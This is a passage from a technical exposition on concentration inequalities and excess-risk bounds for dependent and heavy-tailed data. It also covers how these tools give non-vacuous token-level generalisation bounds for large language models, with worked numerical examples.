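$$\beta(k)=\sup_t\,\mathbb E\big\|\mathbb P(Z_{t+k}\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_t)-\mathbb P(Z_{t+k})\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where $Z_t$ is the observation at step $t$. It measures how much knowing the past changes the forecast for $k$ steps ahead, averaged over possible pasts. For the machine with two modes, $\beta(k)=0.98^k/2$.

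*Blocking* cuts the data into consecutive blocks of length $k$. Any two odd-numbered blocks have at least one whole block between them, so they are nearly independent, and so are the even-numbered ones. We can then replace each group with truly independent blocks if we add about $\beta(k)$ to the failure probability for every block. *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Sergei Bernstein in 1927 and the modern technique to Bin Yu in 1994.

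Splitting 10,000 steps of the machine into blocks of 500 adds only 0.0004 to the failure probability, but it leaves just ten odd and ten even blocks. In the running example of 1,000 hypotheses with $\delta=0.01$, Hoeffding's inequality applied to each group of ten bounds the gap between average loss and risk by 0.80, compared with 0.025 for independent data. Blocking treats the data as if each observation were repeated 500 times in a row, a worst case that rarely occurs.

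### Bernstein's inequality on blocks

Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of a block's sum, which grows like $k$ even if the terms are independent. The variance of the sum then grows like $k$ too, instead of $k^2$. Let $V_1,\dots,V_n$ have mean zero and size at most $b$, and suppose that blocks of length $k$ are independent and have the same distribution. Ziemann and colleagues apply Bernstein's inequality, the counterpart of Freedman's for independent variables, to the block sums. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

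$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^nV_t\le2\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(1/\delta)}n}+\frac{4bk\ln(1/\delta)}{3n},\qquad v_k=\frac1k\operatorname{Var}(V_1+\dots+V_k).$$

The block length multiplies only the second term, which shrinks like $1/n$. For a million variables between −1/2 and 1/2 that are uncorrelated within blocks of 500, the bound is at most $0.0021+0.0015=0.0036$ at $\delta=0.01$. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the same blocks gives 0.034.

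This does not contradict the lower bound by Bresler and colleagues, because $v_k$ includes the correlations within a block. For the machine with the wrong class, $V_t=x_t$ and $v_k$ approaches 99 for long blocks, so the leading term contains the full effect of dependence. But the modes can change slowly while the class is wrong only about some other feature, which takes an independent value at each step. Then the predictable part of the residual doesn't persist, so $v_k$ can be as small as for independent data, and the slow modes affect only the second term.

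Ziemann and colleagues used this idea for linear regression. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* extends it to general classes, where a union bound brings the factor $k$ back unless the class satisfies a further condition. Consider a hypothesis that differs from $f^*$ by $g$, with root mean square $r$, and suppose the noise is at most 1 in size. Up to constants, Bernstein's inequality on blocks bounds the average noise correlation by

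$$r\sqrt{\frac{v\ln(N/\delta)}n}+\frac{k\,\|g\|_\infty\ln(N/\delta)}n,$$

where $v$ is the long-run variance of $w_tg_t/r$ and $\|g\|_\infty$ is the largest value of $|g|$. ERM can choose the hypothesis only if this is at least of order $r^2$. The first term allows an $r^2$ of about $v\ln(N/\delta)/n$. If we know only that $\|g\|_\infty\le1$, the second allows an $r^2$ that is $k$ times $\ln(N/\delta)/n$.

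To fix this, we can require that functions that are small on average are also small everywhere:

$$\|g\|_\infty\le L\,r^\eta\qquad\text{for some }L\text{ and }0<\eta\le1 .$$

The second term then contains an extra factor $r^\eta$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows and eventually outweighs $k$. The paper calls such classes *weakly sub-Gaussian*. Its general condition limits how fast the moments of $g$ grow instead of bounding the maximum of $g$, so $g$ may be unbounded.

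Finite classes with light-tailed differences and linear functions of sub-Gaussian inputs both qualify with $\eta=1$. Many classes with finitely many parameters also qualify, if the predictions change smoothly with the parameters and a large change in the parameters always changes the predictions. Bounded functions of $d$ inputs with $s$ bounded derivatives qualify with $\eta=2s/(2s+d)$ if the density of the inputs is bounded above and below. The class must also be convex or realisable, and the dependence must fade. These results cover only processes that mix, while the martingale results also cover some that do not.

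The burn-in time can be very long. With $k=500$, $L=10$ and $v=1$, the second term falls below the first when $5{,}000\,r^\eta\le1$. For 1,000 hypotheses and $\eta=1$, this takes about 290 million observations if we ignore constants. With $\eta=2/3$, the value for functions of two inputs with two derivatives, it takes more than a trillion.

*Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*, by contrast, compares the data with independent draws from the same distribution and uses *generic chaining*, which optimises the choice of covers at each scale. It bounds the largest gap over the whole class, without using the small variance of functions near $f^*$. The result covers non-convex classes such as single-layer neural networks, allows heavier tails than the normal distribution, and holds for every sample size. However, the bound depends on a reduced effective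 sample size, and the reduction does not disappear after a burn-in time. If a million observations count as 2,000, the rate $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ is 0.062 instead of 0.0037.

### One enormous loss

So far the losses or the noise have had light tails. Suppose the best hypothesis has a loss of 1,000 with probability one in a million and otherwise zero, and a rival always has a loss of 0.09. The best hypothesis has a risk of 0.001 and a second moment of 1. In 10,000 independent observations, the large loss has about a 1% chance of occurring. If it does, the average loss of the best hypothesis is at least 0.1, and ERM chooses the rival, with an excess risk of 0.089. If the losses had sub-Gaussian tails with $\sigma=1$, their average would exceed its mean by more than 0.03 at most about 1% of the time.

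The difference is much larger at small failure probabilities. If the loss is 100,000 with probability $10^{-10}$, the second moment is still 1. One time in a million, ERM selects a rival with a loss of 9, while the sub-Gaussian bound at that probability is 0.053. In general, an average of $n$ losses with variance 1 can exceed its mean by about $1/\sqrt{n\delta}$ with probability $\delta$. Chebyshev's inequality shows that the excess cannot be much larger than this at the same probability.

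If the losses are non-negative, the dependence on $\delta$ is polynomial in only one place. ERM fails if a poor hypothesis looks too good or if $f^*$ looks too bad. The one-sided inequality for non-negative terms, which needs only second moments, controls the first event for all $N$ hypotheses. The second event involves a single fixed hypothesis, so Chebyshev's inequality is enough. If second moments given the past are at most 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

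$$\bar L(\hat f)-\bar L(f^*)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}n}+\sqrt{\frac2{n\delta}} .$$

In the running example this is $0.049+0.141$. At $\delta=10^{-6}$ it is $0.065+14.1$. The number of hypotheses stays inside the logarithm.

### Fuk–Nagaev bounds

The noise correlation in least squares can have either sign, so the one-sided inequality does not control it. With more than two moments, we can use a *Fuk–Nagaev inequality*. Emmanuel Rio proved a version with explicit constants for real-valued martingales, which Mollenhauer and Fiedler (2025), in *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces*, extend to vectors. Suppose that, for some $q>2$, the conditional variances of the increments always add up to at most $\sigma^2$, and their conditional $q$-th absolute moments to at most $C_q^q$. For real-valued sums, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

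$$\max_{t\le n}|S_t|\le\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}+c_q\,C_q\Big(\frac2\delta\Big)^{1/q},$$

where $c_q$ depends only on $q$ and is about 2.66 for $q=4$.

The proof caps each increment at a level $\kappa$. A capped increment has a conditional mean of at most zero, so the exponential supermartingale still works for the capped sum. The amounts above the cap have an expected total of at most $C_q^q/(q\kappa^{q-1})$. We can control them only with Markov's inequality, which introduces the power of $1/\delta$. Setting $\kappa=C_q\delta^{-1/q}$ balances the two parts. The printed proof by Mollenhauer and Fiedler sets large increments to zero instead of capping them. The remaining increments can then have a non-zero mean, so their sum may not be a martingale, but the next step requires it to be one.

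For 10,000 increments with conditional variance 1 and conditional fourth moment 16, the two parts are as follows.

| Failure probability | Variance part | Large-jump part | Bound on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01$ | 326 | 200 | 0.053 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 539 | 2,000 | 0.25 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 689 | 20,000 | 2.1 |

Only the large-jump part of the bound is polynomial in $1/\delta$. The variance part depends on $1/\delta$ only through its logarithm. When we divide the bound by $n$, the large-jump part shrinks like $n^{-3/4}$ for $q=4$, faster than the variance part, so the variance part dominates at any fixed $\delta$ with enough data. A union bound over 1,000 hypotheses raises the bound on the average at $\delta=0.01$ from 0.053 to 0.16.

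Unbounded noise does not always lead to a polynomial term. Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas (2026), in *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*, assume that for every $m\ge2$

$$\mathbb E\big[|w_t|^m\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}\big]\le\tfrac12\,m!\,B^{m-2}\sigma_t^2 .$$

Expanding $e^{\lambda w_t}$ as a power series and summing a geometric series gives a supermartingale for every $\lambda<1/B$. If the $\sigma_t^2$ add up to at most $v$, the sum of the $w_t$ exceeds $\sqrt{2v\ln(1/\delta)}+B\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, satisfies the condition. For 10,000 Laplace terms with variance 1, the bound is 307 at $\delta=0.01$ and only 695 at $\delta=10^{-10}$. Martinez-Taboada and colleagues extend the argument to linear regression with adaptively chosen inputs, and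 their bound does not depend explicitly on the number of features.

### Heavy tails and dependence together

In the linear regression result by Ziemann and colleagues, the error bound has the usual $\ln(1/\delta)$, but the burn-in time can be polynomial in $1/\delta$. If the data have only $s$ moments, the required number of blocks grows like $\delta^{-2/(s-2)}$. Going from $\delta=0.01$ to $\delta=10^{-6}$ then multiplies the number of blocks by 10,000 with four moments and by 10 with ten. Ziemann and colleagues point out that some polynomial dependence is unavoidable for least squares under such weak assumptions.

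*Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization for Linear Regression with Dependent Data* (Brownlees and Guðmundsson, 2022) also allows a misspecified linear model. Its bound on the excess risk is of order $p/n$ for $p$ predictors and $n$ observations, up to a logarithm, which is nearly the best possible rate for independent data. The theorem allows fewer predictors when tails are heavier or mixing is slower. If dependence fades exponentially, $p$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$ when the data have at least three moments, and more slowly than $n^{1/4}$ when they have 2.5. For 10,000 observations, ignoring constants, these limits are 100 and 10 predictors.

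For general convex classes, Roy, Balasubramanian and Erdogdu (2021), in *On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data*, combine blocking with a small-ball condition. They put their tail assumption directly on the product of the noise and the difference between two functions, because the usual symmetrisation argument is not available. The complexity term in their bound depends on the number of blocks rather than the number of observations. When dependence fades exponentially, there are about $\sqrt n$ blocks, so 10,000 observations give about 100.

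### Replacing the average

Polynomial dependence on $\delta$ comes from the average, not from the data alone. Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses*, choose the hypothesis with the smallest *robust estimate* of its risk. They use an estimator by Olivier Catoni, which solves

$$\sum_{t=1}^n\phi\big(\alpha(\ell_t(f)-\mu)\big)=0$$

for $\mu$, where $\phi(x)=\ln(1+x+x^2/2)$ for $x\ge0$ and $\phi(-x)=-\phi(x)$. With $\phi(x)=x$ the solution would be the average. Catoni's function grows only logarithmically, so one enormous loss has little influence.

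The function $\phi$ also makes the exponential-moment proof work with only two moments, because $e^{\phi(x)}\le1+x+x^2/2$ for every $x$, and the expectation of the right side depends only on the mean and the variance. This calculation also works conditionally on the past if the conditional mean is the same number at every time step.

For independent losses with variance at most 1, this method has an excess risk of at most 0.099 in the running example, and the bound rises to 0.13 at $\delta=10^{-6}$. The corresponding bounds for ordinary ERM, on non-negative losses with second moment at most 1, were 0.19 and 14.

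The drawback is that $\alpha$ depends on $\delta$ and on a known upper bound $v$ on the variance. Choosing $\alpha=\sqrt{2/(nv)}$ removes the dependence on $\delta$ but replaces $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$ by $1+\ln(1/\delta)$ in the error for a single hypothesis. Another robust estimator, the *median of means*, averages the losses within groups and takes the median of the group averages, which does not require $v$. Roy and colleagues considered it unclear how to extend such methods to dependent data.

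It is easier to truncate each loss and then run ordinary ERM, but this changes the objective. Suppose one hypothesis always has a loss of 1, and another has a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise zero. If we cap losses at 10, the second appears to have a risk of 0.1, although its true risk is 10. Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky (2023), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, raise this objection and extend the robust estimate to losses with only $1+\epsilon$ moments, for $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. For a finite class, the excess risk is then of order

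$$\Big(\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}n\Big)^{\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)} .$$

The dependence on $\delta$ is still logarithmic, but the rate is slower. When only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, this expression is 0.11 in the running example, compared with 0.035 when the variance is finite. Minimising robust estimates over a large class is hard, so they also propose a gradient method that gives outlying losses less weight.

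### When the best prediction lies between two hypotheses

Suppose the outcome is a coin flip that gives 1 with probability 0.505, and the class contains only the constant predictions 0 and 1. Under squared error, predicting 0 has an excess risk of 0.01 over predicting 1. With 10,000 independent flips, ERM chooses 0 about 16% of the time. If the probability is instead 0.495, ERM wrongly chooses 1 about as often, and no method that must return 0 or 1 can reliably choose the better prediction for both coins. For a larger sample size $n$, we can move the probabilities closer to one half, so the worst-case excess risk shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

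A better concentration inequality cannot help here. The excess loss of predicting 0 is always 1 or −1 and has mean 0.01, so its variance is close to 1 and the Bernstein condition with $\beta=1$ does not hold with a useful constant. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) notes that ERM is not optimal for squared error over non-convex classes.

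But the two candidates are so hard to compare because the truth lies between them, and predicting 1/2 would have a risk of 0.25, about half that of either. The *star estimator*, which Jean-Yves Audibert introduced for finite classes, takes advantage of this. It first finds the ordinary ERM solution $\hat g$. Then it considers every function on a line segment between $\hat g$ and a member of the class, and returns the one with the smallest average loss:

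$$\hat f=\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{f\in\mathcal F,\;0\le\lambda\le1}\hat L\big(\lambda\hat g+(1-\lambda)f\big).$$

In the coin example, the star estimator predicts the observed fraction of ones. If the class is convex, it already contains the segments, so the star estimator is ERM.

*Learning with Square Loss* proves that for every $h$ in the class, the star estimator satisfies

$$\hat L(h)-\hat L(\hat f)\ge\frac1{18}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big(\hat f(x_t)-h(x_t)\big)^2 .$$

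For ERM over a convex class, the constant is 1 instead of 1/18. For ERM over a non-convex class, zero is the only constant that works in general, because two distant hypotheses can have the same average loss. The squared distance on the right-hand side provides the negative quadratic term that realisability provided in the basic inequality. This term cancels the noise correlation and gives a rate of $\ln N/n$ for a finite class. The inequality is purely geometric and holds for any data.

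The rest of the proof assumes independent data and, for unbounded functions, a stronger lower isometry, in which the average square on the data must be at least $1-1/72$ of its expected value rather than half. The constants are also large. For predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, the theorem multiplies $\ln N'/n$ by about 900, where $N'$ is a billion for 1,000 hypotheses, even before we account for covering the segments. The resulting bound on the expected excess risk falls below the Azuma–Hoeffding bound for ERM only after about 14 million observations.

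*Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (2022) proves that the star estimator and a second procedure that also mixes two members of the class achieve the optimal rate $\ln(N/\delta)/n$ with high probability. *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (Vijaykumar, 2021) extends the star estimator to other curved losses, including the logistic loss. All these methods may return a function outside the class, so they don't suit someone who has to pick one of the original hypotheses.

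For dependent data, *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* notes that using the star estimator instead of ERM removes the requirement that the class be convex or realisable. The proof then uses the geometric inequality in place of the basic inequality and handles the dependence by blocking, as before.

| Assumption | Step that uses it | What can happen without it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class contains the true conditional mean | The noise correlation is a martingale | Dependence divides the effective sample size by the mixing time | Bernstein's inequality on blocks, for convex weakly sub-Gaussian classes |
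| Dependence fades (needed for blocking) | Separated blocks are nearly independent | A long run may count as a single block | A realisable model with fresh noise, or many independent runs |
| Losses or noise have light tails | The exponential moment is finite | Part of the error grows like a power of $1/\delta$ | Robust risk estimates in place of averages |
| Losses have finite variance | The robust estimate has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ | The rate is slower than $1/\sqrt n$ | A robust estimate for $1+\epsilon$ moments, which keeps $\ln(1/\delta)$ but not the rate |
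| The class is convex or realisable | A squared distance offsets the noise correlation | ERM has an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, even with independent data | The star estimator |

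## What do these bounds establish about trained language models?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the preceding text (the *context*). Pre-training is approximately ERM, because it adjusts the model's weights to lower its average log loss on a large body of text. Tokens in a document depend heavily on one another, but for a model fixed in advance, the loss on each token minus its expected value given the context is still a martingale difference.

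To get a useful bound from this, we have to deal with the enormous number of possible models and with log loss, which has no upper limit.

### Code lengths as a prior

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) combine Azuma–Hoeffding with a compression-based prior in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Before seeing the data, they choose a code that gives each model a string of bits, with no string the beginning of another. If $|h|$ is the length of model $h$'s string, the values $2^{-|h|}$ add up to at most 1, so they can serve as the prior in a weighted union bound. *Quantisation*, which rounds each model weight to a few bits, gives a short code. A model with $N$ weights of $b$ bits each has a string of about $bN$ bits.

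*Smoothing* puts a limit on the loss by mixing the model's prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$p_s=(1-\alpha)\,p+\frac\alpha V .$$

No token now has a probability below $\alpha/V$. With 50,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.01$, the loss is at most 15.4 nats, and smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.01. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, and a bit is 0.69 nats.)

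For losses in an interval of length $\Delta$ and a text of $n$ tokens, the prior-weighted union bound becomes

$$\bar L(h)\le\hat L(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Earlier bounds for language models counted independent documents instead of tokens. Suppose a data set has 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a model takes a billion bits to encode. For an error rate between 0 and 1, the bound's last term is 5.9 if we count documents and 0.19 if we count tokens. But the token bound does not cover new documents.

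Lotfi and colleagues evaluated GPT-2 models on a data set of 9 billion tokens, and LLaMA2 models quantised to 2 bits per weight on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. A bound is *vacuous* if it is no lower than the loss from guessing uniformly.

| Model | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
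| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These 2024 bounds were the first non-vacuous ones for language models used in practice. Earlier ones covered only models compressed so heavily that they produced ungrammatical text. The new bounds also reflect more than word frequencies, since they are lower than the best bound for a Markov chain, which predicts from the last few tokens alone. That bound was 10.5 bits on the GPT-2 data.

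But the bounds get worse as the models grow, because the code gets longer while the amount of text stays the same. At 2 bits per weight, the code for the 7-billion-parameter model is 14 billion bits long, which adds about 6 percentage points to the bound on how often the model's top guess is wrong. The code for the 70-billion-parameter model adds about 20 points.

One part of the argument has a gap. Lotfi and colleagues use the network to set a different $\alpha$ for each context, which makes the interval lengths random. Azuma–Hoeffding can then fail, as in the stopped coin game. A union bound over a grid of 1,000 values of $\lambda$ repairs the proof and adds only $\ln1000\approx7$ to a code-length term in the millions or billions, so the reported bounds would hardly change.

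### A variance estimate from the model's own predictions

Azuma–Hoeffding allows for a loss of 15 nats at every token, although such losses are rare. Freedman's inequality would account for their rarity, but it requires the variance of the next token's loss, which is unknown. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a version that uses only quantities we can compute.

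Let $\ell_k$ be the loss on token $k$ and $m_k$ its unknown expected value given the context. Let $Y_k$ be any predictable stand-in for $m_k$ such that $\ell_k-Y_k\le\Delta$, and set $A_k=(Y_k-\ell_k)/\Delta$, which is at least −1. For a fixed $s$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb E[1+sA_k\mid\mathcal G_{k-1}]=1+\frac{s(Y_k-m_k)}\Delta\le e^{s(Y_k-m_k)/\Delta} .$$

Dividing each factor $1+sA_k$ by the exponential on the right and multiplying the results together gives a supermartingale. When we take logarithms, the stand-in cancels except inside the function $v(a)=a-\ln(1+a)$. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

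$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n(m_k-\ell_k)\le\frac\Delta s\Big(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^nv(sA_k)\Big).$$

For small deviations, $v(a)$ is about $a^2/2$, so the last sum works like a variance estimate. For $Y_k$, Finzi and colleagues use the loss we would expect if the next token were drawn from the model's own predictions. This expected loss depends only on the context, so it is predictable. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the expected and actual losses are both 0.69 nats whichever token occurs, so the deviation is zero. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the expected loss is 0.33, and the actual loss is 0.11 if the more likely token occurs and 2.30 if the other does.

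*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) had already bounded an average of changing conditional means using squared deviations from any predictable guess, although Finzi and colleagues present their inequality as new. Their inequality keeps $v$ instead of replacing it with a multiple of the square, so it is somewhat sharper for the same $s$.

A union bound over the coded models and a finite grid $K$ of values of $s$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)/n$ with the complexity per token,

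$$C=\frac{|h|\ln2+\ln(|K|/\delta)}n .$$

For a suitable $\alpha$, the smoothed model $h_s$ then satisfies

$$\bar L(h_s)\le\hat L(h)+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C} .$$

The first added term comes from the range of the loss. The last term accounts for the effect of smoothing, since increasing $\alpha$ raises the loss but narrows its range. The *loss variation* $\Sigma$ comes from the sum of $v(sA_k)$ and the choice of $s$, and we can compute it from the training data.

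### A gap of 1.8 nats

Finzi and colleagues work through an example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio of tokens to parameters is roughly *compute-optimal*, meaning that it gives about the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The complexity per token is $3\ln2/20\approx0.104$, whatever the size of the model. With $\Sigma=0.1$, the three terms are

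$$C\ln V\approx1.12,\qquad\Sigma\sqrt C\approx0.03,\qquad\sqrt{2C}\approx0.46 .$$

They add up to 1.6 nats per token, slightly less than the 1.8 that Finzi and colleagues quote. With a gap of 1.8 nats, the model's typical probability for the correct token could be six times lower on new text than on the training data.

Azuma–Hoeffding with the best smoothing would give about 3.0 nats. Most of the improvement over that figure comes from multiplying the range by $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C/2}$. The $C\ln V$ term contributes 70% of the total, and the loss variation contributes only 2%.

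Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on compute-optimal checkpoints of Pythia, a family of public models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits per parameter. They dropped the largest model because its quantisation failed. For the others, the loss variation fell with size roughly as $0.27+8337\,N^{-0.54}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The loss variation is therefore about 0.75 at 70 million parameters and 0.31 at 6.9 billion, both well above the 0.1 in the example. With these values, the formula gives a gap of 2.3 nats for the smallest model and 2.1 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

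Larger models also lose less accuracy when quantised to a fixed number of bits, which lowers the training loss in the bound. The bounds therefore improve with scale, but $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$ depend only on the bits per parameter, the tokens per parameter and the vocabulary. At 4 bits per parameter, these terms keep the gap above 2.0 nats for models of any size.

To close the gap, larger models would have to need fewer bits per parameter. To argue that this is possible, Finzi and colleagues used the area between a model's training-loss curve and its final loss to estimate how much information the model absorbs. If the loss approaches its limit like $n^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, this area grows like $n^{1-\beta}$, more slowly than the number of tokens. But the area does not correspond to an actual code for the model, so this part of the argument is only a forecast.

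### Coding the training process

*Requential Coding*, a July 2026 follow-up by Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, provides such a code by training a student model on text that it generates itself. At each step the student generates candidate batches of text, and a teacher model trained on real data selects one for the student to train on, so that the selected batches are distributed like the teacher's own output. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the code only has to record which one was selected. This takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which is small when their output distributions are similar.

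The length of this code is random because it depends on which candidates the teacher picks. Its difference from the sum of its conditional means is a martingale. Qiu and colleagues bound the variance of this martingale and apply Chebyshev's inequality. For a model with 100 million parameters, they estimate that the code exceeds its predicted length by less than 1% with 99% probability. Finding the code would take time exponential in the divergence, but the generalisation bound depends only on the code's length.

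For compute-optimal models, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter. With a loss variation of 0.3, Finzi and colleagues' formula then gives a gap of about 0.7 nats, a third of the gap at 4 bits per parameter. The new bound was tighter than one that assumed 4-bit quantisation with no loss of accuracy, in tests on web text with models of up to a billion parameters. Unlike the bounds for LLaMA2, it also improved with model size for a fixed amount of data.

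The number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size. If this continued, the gap would vanish for very large models, but Qiu and colleagues fitted the trend to only five models per data set. The guarantee also covers only the student, not the teacher, which is the model that learned from real text.

The same code can show when repeating data stops helping. Qiu and colleagues trained a model on repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the code grew longer with every pass, and the bound was lowest after about one pass. A code based on the final weights would have stayed the same length.

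*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of sparse features a model uses instead of its code length. The paper's best bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, just below the 15.62 for uniform guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the best bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for uniform guessing.

### Why training need not reach the minimum

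The bounds here hold for every coded model, including one that does not minimise its loss. Training a large language model does not reach the exact minimum, and quantising and smoothing the model afterwards moves it further away. A poorly trained model has a larger $\hat L(h)$ on the right-hand side. Missing the minimum would matter for an excess-risk bound, which compares ERM's choice with the best hypothesis.

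This is also why Lotfi and colleagues could evaluate LLaMA2 models without knowing their training data. The bounds show only that the trained model does nearly as well on redrawn tokens as on the original ones, not that it is one of the better models in the class.

Testing a particular model on held-out text is a better way to find out how well it predicts. If the model was fixed before that text arrived, no union bound is needed. With a million held-out tokens, $\alpha=0.01$ and $\delta=0.01$, Azuma–Hoeffding bounds the gap by 0.023 nats. A code-length bound is useful for explaining why a low training loss carries over to new text.

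### The same contexts with new next tokens

All these token-level bounds limit the conditional risk of the quantised and smoothed model. This is the model's average expected loss when the contexts in the training data stay fixed and a new next token is drawn for each from the true distribution of text.

How much this tells us depends on how predictable text is. If every context in the training data fully determined the next token, the new tokens would match the old ones. A lookup table of the training data would then have zero conditional risk, even if it failed completely on all other text.

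Lotfi and colleagues reply that real contexts usually allow many continuations, especially at the start of a sentence. They used a LLaMA2 model to redraw tokens in training contexts and found that the entropy of its predictions was often high. The losses of four GPT-2 models on the redrawn tokens had a correlation of 97.9% with the models' accuracy on other tasks. This correlation is weak evidence, because there were only four models and both loss and accuracy improve with model size.

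Bounds that cover new documents require further assumptions. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) assumes independent training documents and a specific model of how text is generated, and bounds the loss only on the last token. *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues, uses Rademacher complexity and allows for dependence between tokens.

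When a model generates text, its own output becomes part of the context, so an early mistake can lead to contexts that rarely occurred in training. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) handles this by assuming that each context's probability during generation is at most a fixed multiple of its probability during pre-training. The token-level bounds do not provide such a multiple.

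### Fine-tuning needs its own bound

Developers usually fine-tune a model after pre-training, which changes both its weights and its purpose. Lotfi and colleagues found worse next-token bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2 than for the originals. These bounds measure prediction of ordinary text, so they give little evidence of how well the chat versions work as chatbots.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the success rate directly for models trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They treat the prompts as independent draws, so they need no martingale. Only the change in the weights has to be coded, because the pre-trained model was fixed beforehand. (This assumes that the pre-training data did not contain the prompts.)

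There are far fewer prompts than tokens, so the change has to be tiny. With 10,000 prompts and many sampled answers to each, a 100-bit change lowers the guaranteed success rate by about 6 percentage points at $\delta=0.01$, while a 10,000-bit change lowers it by 59. Zhu and colleagues therefore train a large teacher by reinforcement learning and distil it into a student with very few adjustable numbers. The bound still applies because it does not depend on how the student was found. The students kept 84–97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning. Their guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's and within 6–11% of their accuracy on the training prompts.
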